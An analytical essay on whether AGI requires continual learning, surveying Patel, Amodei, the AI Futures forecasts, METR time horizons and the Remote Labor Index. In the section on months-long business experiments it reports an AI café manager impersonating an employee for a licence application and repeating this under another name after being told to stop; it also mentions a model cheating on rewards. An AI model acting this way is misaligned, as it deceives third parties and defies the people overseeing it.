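In June 2026, Patel made a stronger argument. AI companies are mainly betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to solve problems. Patel objected that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point.

Computer use is easy to check, for example by seeing whether an agent ordered the right item. But a thousand agents can't keep practising the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at computer use than at coding. Developers can build copies of websites for agents to practise on, and better coding models should make this much cheaper.

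They can't easily copy an election, a court case or a new business. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether that speech mattered. Current training methods need far more examples than people do, so Patel concludes that models will have to learn such skills from scarce experience, much of which they can get only once they are deployed.

This argument is convincing about direct practice, but a model might not need to practise running for office if other training had taught it how to learn from new situations. Patel accepts that this is an open question. He sees a possible sign of weak generalisation in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Amodei was explaining a specific problem with context length, so his remark is weak evidence about whether skills learned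 in one kind of work transfer to another.

Even if a model must learn while in use, it could do so in context. Patel objects that this takes too much memory. In Llama 3 70B, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token of context. The model's weights, spread over its 15 trillion training tokens, come to about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million times less. These figures compare memory use fairly, but they are a poor measure of learning. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so nearly all of those 320 kilobytes hold intermediate results that the model could compute again from the text.

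Patel also argues that compressing experience into general lessons helps people apply it elsewhere. But gradient updates usually need a lot of data, and a single job provides little. Cursor's Tab can learn from its users because they all give it feedback on the same narrow task, whereas a firm that wants a model to learn to handle disputed invoices may have only a few dozen of them.

Patel proposes two solutions. The first is on-policy self-distillation, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' work, but with a long work session in the teacher's context instead of an example. The second, which he calls more speculative, is "dreaming", where a model builds a simulation of its job and practises there. He compares it to EfficientZero, a program that could probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game because it played dozens of imagined games for each real step.

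Dreaming fits awkwardly with the rest of Patel's argument, because if a model could simulate an election well enough to learn from it, a developer could have used the same simulation before release. The idea makes more sense for details available only on the job. For example, an assistant could rehearse on last year's invoices and compare its decisions with what the firm did.

### Six months in a context window

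Amodei gave the opposing view in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He thought broad training and in-context learning together might be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there.

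Amodei used programming as his example. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large codebase, while a model can read it into its context. He said that a lack of experience at the company was not among the main complaints he saw about Anthropic's coding agent. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, and that few other jobs have one. A video editor learns what an audience enjoys partly by noticing many small things that nobody writes down.

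Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise as pretraining did. Early language models, trained on narrow collections of text, did poorly on other kinds. Models trained on a broad sample of the web began to handle tasks they had never seen, such as estimating a house's price from other houses' sizes and prices. On this view, companies train models to use particular office programs mainly to add variety, and don't need to cover every skill. Amodei is less sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

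He also said that nothing fundamental prevents longer contexts, and called them an engineering problem. Figures for existing systems suggest that the problem is large. Epoch AI's estimate of what an office worker reads and thinks implies about 18 million tokens over six months. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, the cache would take up about 1.3 terabytes, nearly twice as much as the model's weights. Storing it would take 16 H800 chips, as many as a private copy of the model would need. That would cost about $280,000 a year for each assistant, which few firms would pay.

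A firm could load the cache only when needed, and designs that compress the cache or read only parts of it would cost less. But the model might not use six months of stored experience well, and current models differ widely in how much they gain from longer contexts.

The two men disagree mainly about whether AI needs to learn on the job to have most of its economic impact. Amodei didn't think it did, though he said Anthropic was also working on letting a single model learn this way and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

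### Learning from one version to the next

Models could also learn between versions, even if no copy learns while it works. A developer would collect what a million copies did in a week, train the next version on it and release it to everyone. People accumulate knowledge in a similar way, with each generation teaching the next what it has worked out. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, suggested in a reply to Patel's essay that companies might add such training every week and later every day. Cursor already does this for one product on a five-hour cycle.

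Experience alone isn't enough, because a model learns nothing, on average, from unselected samples of its own output. If $p_w(x)$ is the probability that it writes text $x$, the average gradient from training on its own samples is

$$\sum_x p_w(x)\,\nabla \log p_w(x) = \sum_x \nabla p_w(x) = \nabla \sum_x p_w(x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Suppose an assistant puts a type of invoice in folder A 70% of the time and in folder B 30% of the time. Training on all its choices would leave those probabilities unchanged on average. But software often samples the model's likelier choices more heavily to make answers more predictable, and training on those samples can make the model more confident without any new evidence. At a common setting (a temperature of 0.5), the software would choose A about 84% of the time. Training on those choices would raise the model's own probability of choosing A to about 84%,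 and a second round would raise it to 97%, even if B were correct.

The useful information has to come from something that separates good work from bad, such as users' corrections, test results or a proof checker. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could supply this information for itself indefinitely. He expects that some mistakes would get into the training data, and that training on them would make the next version more confident in them and lead to further mistakes. The middle route partly avoids this problem because deployment provides outside feedback, but that feedback is slow or ambiguous in the kinds of work Patel worries about.

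The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes a different objection. It distinguishes a model's general understanding of the world (its "world model") from its record of the current situation (its "world state"). Monthly training on successful coding sessions could make a model a better programmer, but it wouldn't supply facts such as which customer complained this morning or why a team abandoned a design last week. Those facts exist only in the context, so the essay concludes that such retraining can't fully automate jobs.

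The distinction is useful, but the conclusion is too strong. An employee also needs both general skill and knowledge of the current situation, but the two don't have to be stored in the same place. Retraining could supply the skill, and notes could supply the knowledge. Developers could train note-taking directly by having a model do one task, write notes and use them on a second task, then rewarding it for its results on both. The firm's private information would stay out of the shared weights.

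This arrangement may still miss tacit skill specific to one workplace, such as an editor's sense of what a particular audience likes. Pooling favours lessons that many users share, and one firm's few examples would have little influence on a shared update. Whether learning between versions counts as learning on the job therefore depends partly on how similar the job is across workplaces.

### Who directs the learning, and where knowledge is kept

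Some researchers think the more important question is who decides what a system learns. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that deployed models "learn essentially *nothing*" and that human experts do the learning for them by choosing data, rewards and training stages. This is accurate for the weights but too strong for whole products, since newer models do improve from their own notes. The researchers argue for autonomous learning because the real world keeps changing and no dataset, however large, can cover every case.

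Their proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, and System B learns by acting and seeing the results. An assistant might use System A to learn from old invoices, and System B to file new ones and learn from which ones the accountant moves. System A finds compact descriptions of a complicated world, so System B has less to search through by trial and error. System M decides when to observe, when to act and which experiences to learn from, choices that engineers now make.

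Building such a system would require an inner loop and an outer loop. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, the inner loop would change Systems A and B during an agent's lifetime while System M stayed fixed. The outer loop would improve System M over millions of simulated lifetimes, favouring agents that learn quickly in unpredictable environments. So even this design keeps the rules for learning fixed during an agent's lifetime. It also has Patel's problem with rehearsal, because the simulations would need realistic physical and social behaviour.

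By this standard, Cursor's updates don't make Composer an autonomous learner, because Cursor's engineers choose the rewards and correct them when the model cheats. A model with frozen weights that decided for itself what to study and record would have some of the autonomy that Dupoux and colleagues want, though they also want the learning systems to change.

Han and colleagues propose a different division, with reasoning in the network and knowledge in an external memory. Their model would have a small context window, because they suspect that long ones lead a network to rely on accidental patterns. Reinforcement learning would train it to search the memory, use a few items and write back what it worked out. New knowledge could then go into the memory without changing the network. They agree with Amodei that a model can learn a job without weight updates, but disagree with him about using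 ever longer contexts.

They also want models to learn reasoning through rewards from the start, beginning with simple artificial tasks, instead of first imitating human text. In their experiment on a small Go board, a program trained only by reinforcement learning played against programs that had first imitated experts and then had reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from that imitation. It won 66% of its games when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was stricter. This supports their concern about imitation, but the experiment didn't test the memory design. Language models that started with human text have since done original mathematics, so early imitation can't be as limiting as they feared.

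Their paper acknowledges the view that knowledge and reasoning may be inseparable in practice, which overlaps with Byrnes's argument. An external memory can store the definition of a matrix, but the network itself may have to learn to use matrices fluently. If so, separating knowledge from reasoning would work for facts and rules but not for deep new concepts.

### Tests that could separate the positions

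The table gives four experiments on which the positions make different predictions.

| Experiment | Result that would favour frozen weights | Result that would favour changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a field from the training data, then supply its textbooks | The model solves hard problems that go beyond the books | It can only repeat or look things up, while a copy trained on the books goes further |
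| Train a transformer on records of learners that stop well before mastery | It keeps improving past the best play in the records | It levels off near the best recorded play |
| Give one copy six months of experience through context and notes, and train another on the same experience | Both copies keep improving at a similar rate | The frozen copy levels off and the other continues |
| Train only on repeatable tasks, then test on slow, one-off work | The model learns quickly within each new job | It does well only on work similar to its training |

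The first experiment needs the trained copy for comparison because, if both copies failed, the model might be too weak to learn the subject by either method. It would also be hard to remove all traces of linear algebra, which appears throughout physics, statistics and computer science. The second experiment is much cheaper and would directly test Byrnes's claim about imitation, though success in a simple game would not show that a language model could build a new science.

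The fourth tests the AI companies' bet. Its results would arrive slowly, for the same reason that such work is hard to use in training. A model might also do well because it had read about similar cases, so the test should compare the model's performance in its first month with its sixth and include information that was not available before the model's release.

To test the middle route, a developer could retrain one model on the experience of every participating firm and another on the same data with one firm left out. Both models would then work at the omitted firm, first without notes and then with them. If they did equally well without notes, pooling would have supplied general skill but little that was specific to the firm. If the model trained on the firm's data did better without notes but not with them, the firm could keep its specific knowledge outside the weights. If that model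 still did better when both had good notes, that would be evidence for the tacit knowledge Patel describes.

The six-month comparison would be the most informative for ordinary jobs, because both copies would have the same experience and differ only in how they learn from it. The trained copy could still do worse for an incidental reason, such as forgetting older skills, which would be evidence against current training methods more than against weight changes in general. A lasting lead for the trained copy would be stronger evidence that weight changes help, provided the frozen copy had good notes and enough context to use them.

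## How the question enters forecasts of AGI

Forecasters can't wait six months to compare frozen and trained copies of a model, so they have to guess the result. They face two questions: whether AGI requires continual learning and, if so, when developers will achieve it. Many published forecasts don't separate these questions, which makes it hard to see why their dates differ so much.

### Combining the two answers

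Let $n$ be the probability that AGI requires continual learning, and $a$ the probability of AGI by some chosen date if it doesn't. If it does, developers solve continual learning in time with probability $s$, and AGI then follows by the same date with probability $b$. The overall probability is

$$P(\text{AGI}) = (1-n)\,a + n\,s\,b$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $n$, $a$ and $b$ are all 0.5 and $s$ is 0.4. The first term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, for a total of 0.35. If new evidence lowers $n$ to 0.2, the terms become 0.40 and 0.04, and the total rises to 0.44.

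Greatly revising the probability that AGI requires continual learning therefore moves this forecast by only 9 points. Even certainty that AGI requires it gives 0.20, and certainty that it doesn't gives 0.50. The other inputs can matter just as much. With $n$ back at 0.5, doubling $s$ to 0.8 raises the forecast to 0.45.

The formula treats continual learning as either required for AGI or irrelevant to it, although continual learning might only make AGI cheaper or bring it sooner. The value of $n$ also depends on what AGI means, and $n$ could be low if AGI means outperforming engineers at writing code. If AGI means matching an employee who has spent six months in a job, it requires some kind of continual learning by definition, though keeping good notes might be enough.

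### Forecasters who saw a bottleneck

In the saxophone essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He saw no obvious way to fit such learning into current models, but pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He expected that if AI progress stopped in 2025, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

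Patel also thought that the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply after 2030. Companies had been increasing the compute in their largest training runs more than fourfold a year, and he expected them to run short of chips, power and money. A delay in solving continual learning could therefore delay AGI by even longer, by pushing the remaining work into a period of slower progress.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defined AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected it within "the next decade or two", and human-level continual learning in 5 to 10 years. As evidence, he cited AI companies' spending on training environments that taught models to use browsers and Excel. He argued that this money was wasted if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

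Patel accepted that teaching a model to use a browser once is more efficient than having every copy learn it, but he didn't think this held for most of what people do at work. He described a biologist who had to judge whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a training pipeline for every such task in every laboratory.

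Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the bottleneck. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make agents work properly. He listed continual learning among several missing abilities, along with computer use and intelligence, and thought the field might need only three to five more big papers to solve continual learning.

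In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts that Karpathy called coding agents slop in October and compared them to a powerful alien tool in December. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning between those months, and attributes the agents' improvement to more compute and reinforcement learning. Karpathy's reversal concerned programming, so it doesn't necessarily shorten his forecast of a decade for everything else. But it shows that one of the best-informed sceptics had overestimated how much the missing abilities would hold agents back.

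Dario Amodei was the most prominent dissenter. In mid-2025 he said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". By February 2026 he also doubted that most of AI's economic impact depended on it. These views help explain why Anthropic's dates for AGI have been among the earliest. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites 2027 and 2028 as typical of the boldest predictions from Anthropic and OpenAI.

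### Patel's revision

Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.

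Patel still thinks learning matters. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that their lack of basic learning abilities still limits their usefulness. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor". That job was his test of on-the-job learning in June 2025, and he thinks the best models still fail it.

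Patel has changed his view of how the problem will be solved. He now thinks models may master AI research as they mastered mathematics, because a computer can check many of its results, and that they may do so before they can learn an ordinary job. They could then find the missing learning methods themselves. In December 2025 he had called this idea "super implausible", because it required a system without a child's learning abilities to solve a problem that researchers had failed to solve for most of a century. In the formula, his $n$ is still high, but his $s$ and $b$ have risen a lot.

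Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, had made the argument in reply to Patel's first essay. He gave a 50% chance of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that once AI could automate coding, research would speed up so much that an advance people expected in 2032 might arrive later in the year that coding was automated.

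A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that much of the work in AI research is turning a vague goal into a measurement that models can't exploit. Patel replied that good measurements already exist, such as a model's loss on unseen text or how fast it masters a video game it has never played. The video game is especially useful because it measures learning directly. But a game takes hours, while testing whether an AI editor improves over six months takes six months. Automated researchers could try many ideas on games and still have to wait to find out whether any worked in an office.

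### Sholto Douglas's prediction for 2026

Few forecasts about continual learning are specific enough to check. One exception is the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's prediction in December 2025 that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the prediction looks wrong on any strict reading. No leading model is known to update its weights during use, and Patel made his complaint about video editing as recently as 24 November.

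Read more loosely, Douglas's prediction was partly right, because Cursor now updates Composer from its users' feedback and newer models learn more from their own notes. In February, Mowshowitz predicted that notes, saved skills and context would solve the problem well enough, and that this would be clear within the year. That prediction has held up better, though "well enough" is as hard to score as "satisfying". Patel forecast that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real but partial progress. Composer roughly fits, but it came from a coding company rather than one of the largest laboratories.

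### The case for an overhang

An overhang is a build-up of abilities and known methods that one further step could suddenly release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that there may be one in continual learning. Models have two enormous memories, their weights and their context windows, but no way to move what they learn in context into their weights. The Titans and Hope architectures suggest how small weight updates could do this, and the essay predicts that similar techniques will appear in leading models fairly soon.

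The essay bases its argument about timelines on an analogy with reinforcement learning. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months for six years, then every four to five months from 2024, and many people credit reinforcement learning for the acceleration. Weight updates could cause a similar acceleration, because agents on long tasks currently lose information whenever they compact their history.

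If this is right, $s$ and $b$ both rise. With $n$ still at 0.5 and the other numbers again invented, increasing $s$ from 0.4 to 0.7 and $b$ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the overall probability from 0.35 to 0.53.

The technical evidence supports a much smaller increase. Researchers have tested Titans and Hope only in small models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that *Nested Learning* was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". By Liu's standard, a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew. *Nested Learning*'s first author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that the work was enough.

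A commenter on the overhang essay argued that data is the main obstacle. Long training texts are mostly books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. A design like Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, but nobody would know, because nobody has trained it on examples of such learning. If data is the obstacle, AI companies could remove it fairly quickly by paying for suitable data, and agents at work already produce records of failure and correction. This objection is therefore less damaging to the overhang argument than Liu's.

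### Why it might not shorten timelines

Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI training compute, argued soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that continual learning need not bring AGI any closer before 2029. Pretraining gives a model broad but fairly shallow abilities, while RLVR can produce superhuman ability only in the narrow skills for which developers have built tasks. Nesov thinks that AGI at current levels of compute would need a method as strong as RLVR and as broad as pretraining. Continual learning could help a model remember its job from week to week, but it would provide neither that strength nor that breadth.

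In the formula, this is an argument that $b$ is low. An office assistant that learned every client's habits could be very valuable without being able to design a new drug. Nesov expects such assistants to increase adoption and help pay for the huge data centres of 2028 to 2030, so continual learning could speed up AGI indirectly. By 2029 to 2031, companies may have enough compute to try more general reinforcement learning. One proposal is to have a model reason before predicting each word of ordinary text and reward it for correct predictions. This method would apply to any subject. A critic replied that training a larger model would make better use of the same compute.

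Nesov makes an important exception for systems that apply RLVR to themselves to gain new skills. An assistant that noticed it was bad at reading contracts, built practice tasks and trained on them would get past the limit Nesov describes. Whether continual learning shortens timelines therefore depends on what a system can learn. Acquiring any skill a job requires would contribute a great deal to AGI, but many of the methods tested so far are closer to remembering a firm's filing rule, which contributes little.

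### What the AI Futures Model counts

Kokotajlo and his colleagues mostly avoid the question by extrapolating trends. Their AI Futures Model simulates AI research at a leading company. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. The original version estimated how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) this would take by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also choose research directions and experiments well enough to replace the human researchers. After that comes AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

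The simulation has no separate setting for continual learning. If poor memory makes today's agents fail at long tasks, their time horizons are already shorter as a result. Extending the trend then assumes that developers will overcome this weakness about as fast as they overcame earlier ones. That assumption could easily be wrong if poor memory matters little on tasks that take a day but a lot on tasks that take six months.

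Outside the simulation, Kokotajlo calls continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible limits of current methods, but he isn't sure that AI needs either to automate AI research. Learning from all deployed agents together might make up for inefficient use of data, and large collections of files and regular weight updates might substitute for true continual learning. The final milestone depends much more on learning, because it covers almost every profession. The forecast is also weakest there, since the AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

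AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that doesn't rely on time horizons. They were dissatisfied with horizons because nobody knows which one corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The new method uses coding uplift, $U$, which is how many times faster engineers write software with AI. It assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

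$$U(t) - 1 = (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift $U_0$ of 2, a doubling time $d$ of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. A third method based on AI companies' revenue gave a similar date, which the AI Futures Project found mildly reassuring. But all three methods extend recent growth, so all three would be wrong if the last part of an engineer's job required months of learning about one company's software.

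The largest change came in November. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, in even their most aggressive simulation, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

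No advance in continual learning contributed to this revision, which depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report because it considered them commercially sensitive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but worries that some people are overreacting.

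### Surveys and other forecasts

In 2026, the organisers of a small survey asked AI safety researchers about continual learning. Ten replied, one of whom asked that their answers not be published, and only six or seven answered each forecasting question. Five of seven thought it less likely than not that agents with continual learning would be widespread within three years, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI would have this ability. The organisers defined transformative AI as AI that can do most full-time jobs, or work that earns more than half of all wages.

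On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. The sample is far too small to estimate what the field thinks, but the spread shows that even people who study the subject disagree widely. The two majority views are also less closely linked than they seem, because an ability can exist in a laboratory long before it is widespread. Transformative AI could therefore have continual learning and still arrive within three years. One respondent gave a 40% chance to widespread use and about 65% to working prototypes kept off the market by cost, reliability or security.

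Larger surveys usually ask about AGI as a whole. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median dates are conditional on this happening this century. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives newer forecasts from Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil.

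| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | July 2026 | AI research fully automated | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Below 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
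| Patel | November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
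| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

AGI forecasts differ in their milestones almost as much as in their dates. Automating AI research may not require learning an unfamiliar workplace, but matching professionals in every occupation probably does. Wording can also change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so most of that gap probably comes from how people respond to the question's wording. But some of it could reflect a belief that doing a job takes more than doing its tasks one at a time.

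The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members may now expect earlier dates. Still, the gap between the panel's dates and the November forecasts is too large for a few months of news to explain easily.

### Progress without known weight updates

If the lack of continual learning is a serious bottleneck, models that don't update their weights in use should eventually stop improving at valuable work, but so far they have improved very quickly. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The trend has therefore become steeper since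 the overhang essay, without the weight updates that the essay predicted would cause this.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score may therefore reflect one model more than the whole industry, though 21% is still about eight times the best result of 13 months earlier.

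These results are strong evidence against the view that frozen models were close to their limit in 2025. They are weaker evidence about whether AGI needs continual learning, because both tests favour work that a newcomer can do. Clients hire freelancers for projects that an outsider can complete from a written brief, and they tend to give work that depends on knowing the firm well to employees.

METR's comparison has a similar limit. Wiblin points out that its human testers have never seen the codebases before, and that an engineer who knew the software well might need only a tenth of the time. A 27-hour task would then take an experienced employee less than three hours. If the trend continues, AI systems would make up this factor of ten in only about 3.3 doublings, or one year. The correction matters much more if an employee's advantage keeps growing with each month in the job.

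A simple extrapolation has the same problem. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would reach that length in about 19 months, around the middle of 2028. But a coding project that would take a newcomer 1,000 hours is different from a job in which the employee's judgement improves over 1,000 hours. A model can often split the project into parts and test each one, whereas in the job it has to find out what its colleagues want, and the quality of its work in the sixth month depends partly on what it learned in the first.

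The half-success standard also groups tasks a model always completes with tasks it never completes, and the difference matters to employers. According to METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin reports it, a model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks will always succeed on a third of them, sometimes succeed on another third and never succeed on the rest. More attempts help with the middle group, but a frozen model will keep failing on the last group unless something in its context changes.

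### Months in one job

A few experiments have put AI in charge of a real business for months, and the results were much worse. Wiblin describes two by the company Andon Labs. At a café in Stockholm, an AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. At a shop in San Francisco, the balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. The café's AI manager also impersonated an employee when applying for an alcohol licence. After being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name, which is a poor sign for its ability to learn from feedback.

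Poor learning may not be the main reason for these losses. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, and rent in San Francisco is very high. Wiblin blames a lack of long-term strategy, which an AI could have from its first day without learning anything on the job. Results were similarly poor on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that imitates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files. Claude Fable 5, the best model in July, met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks. All these figures predate the models of autumn 2026.

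Wiblin noted that no existing test measures whether AI is improving faster on messy work or on well-defined work. For continual learning, the most relevant measurement would be how much a model improves with time in one job, compared with a person. Kokotajlo listed a similar measure, the slope of performance over time, as evidence that could change his forecast a lot in either direction. Epoch AI's ten-game test measures such a slope on a small scale. A similar result covering the first six months of an accounting job would be much more informative than another doubling of the time horizon.

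### How fast progress could be after a merger

Even people who expect continual learning to arrive late may expect very rapid change once it does. In Patel's scenario from June 2025, copies of one model work throughout the economy. One learns to prepare taxes, another to edit videos and a third to draft contracts, and the developer merges what they learn. The shared model would soon have experience of nearly every job. Patel thought it might quickly become effectively superintelligent, even without further improvements to its algorithms. In a later version, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge, specialised agents bring their experience back to a central model, which learns from it in batches.

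People can't combine experience like this. A firm with 1,000 consultants has to rely on meetings, training and documents to spread what each one learns, and much of it never spreads. So the scenario gives a good reason to expect AI with continual learning to improve faster than any individual employee, but it doesn't show that the improvement would keep accelerating.

Patel himself raised the main objection in December 2025. The first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth would probably see very little that was new. He suggested that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. As an invented example, suppose the shared model's error rate is proportional to

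$$N^{-0.1}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies. Going from one copy to 1,000 would halve the error rate. Halving it again would take a million copies. The small gains from Cursor's updates to Composer are at least consistent with this.

Running more copies of an AI system also doesn't make results arrive sooner. A million agents can try a million sales pitches in a day, but if a contract takes a year to succeed or fail, they all have to wait a year to learn from the result. For slow work like this, pooling what the copies learn would help less than one would expect from the number of copies.

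Ryan Greenblatt also considers how much computation learning on the job would take. He estimates that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expects AI training runs to reach about 10²⁷, some 3,000 times more. If a model could learn from each experience as well as a talented person, using a similar amount of computation, companies would already have enough compute to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. If learning that well took much more computation, progress would be slower. Greenblatt therefore doubts that the first systems to learn on the job will match people in both how well they learn and how little computation they need. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do.

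Patel also expected the first company to release continual learning to offer only a partial form of it. Rivals would work out how it worked, and all of them would improve it over several years. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. On this view, no single company gets a runaway lead, because earlier advantages, such as having the most users, have not produced one.

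By November 2026 Patel expected most of the speed to come from automated research instead. He thinks it could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. That would be about six times the usual pace, compared with the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues estimate for Anthropic today. Automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments, and Wiblin thinks replacing a company's entire research staff with AI might only double its rate of progress. If automated researchers did find a good method of continual learning, pooled experience would add to the speed-up, but by then it might no longer be the main cause.
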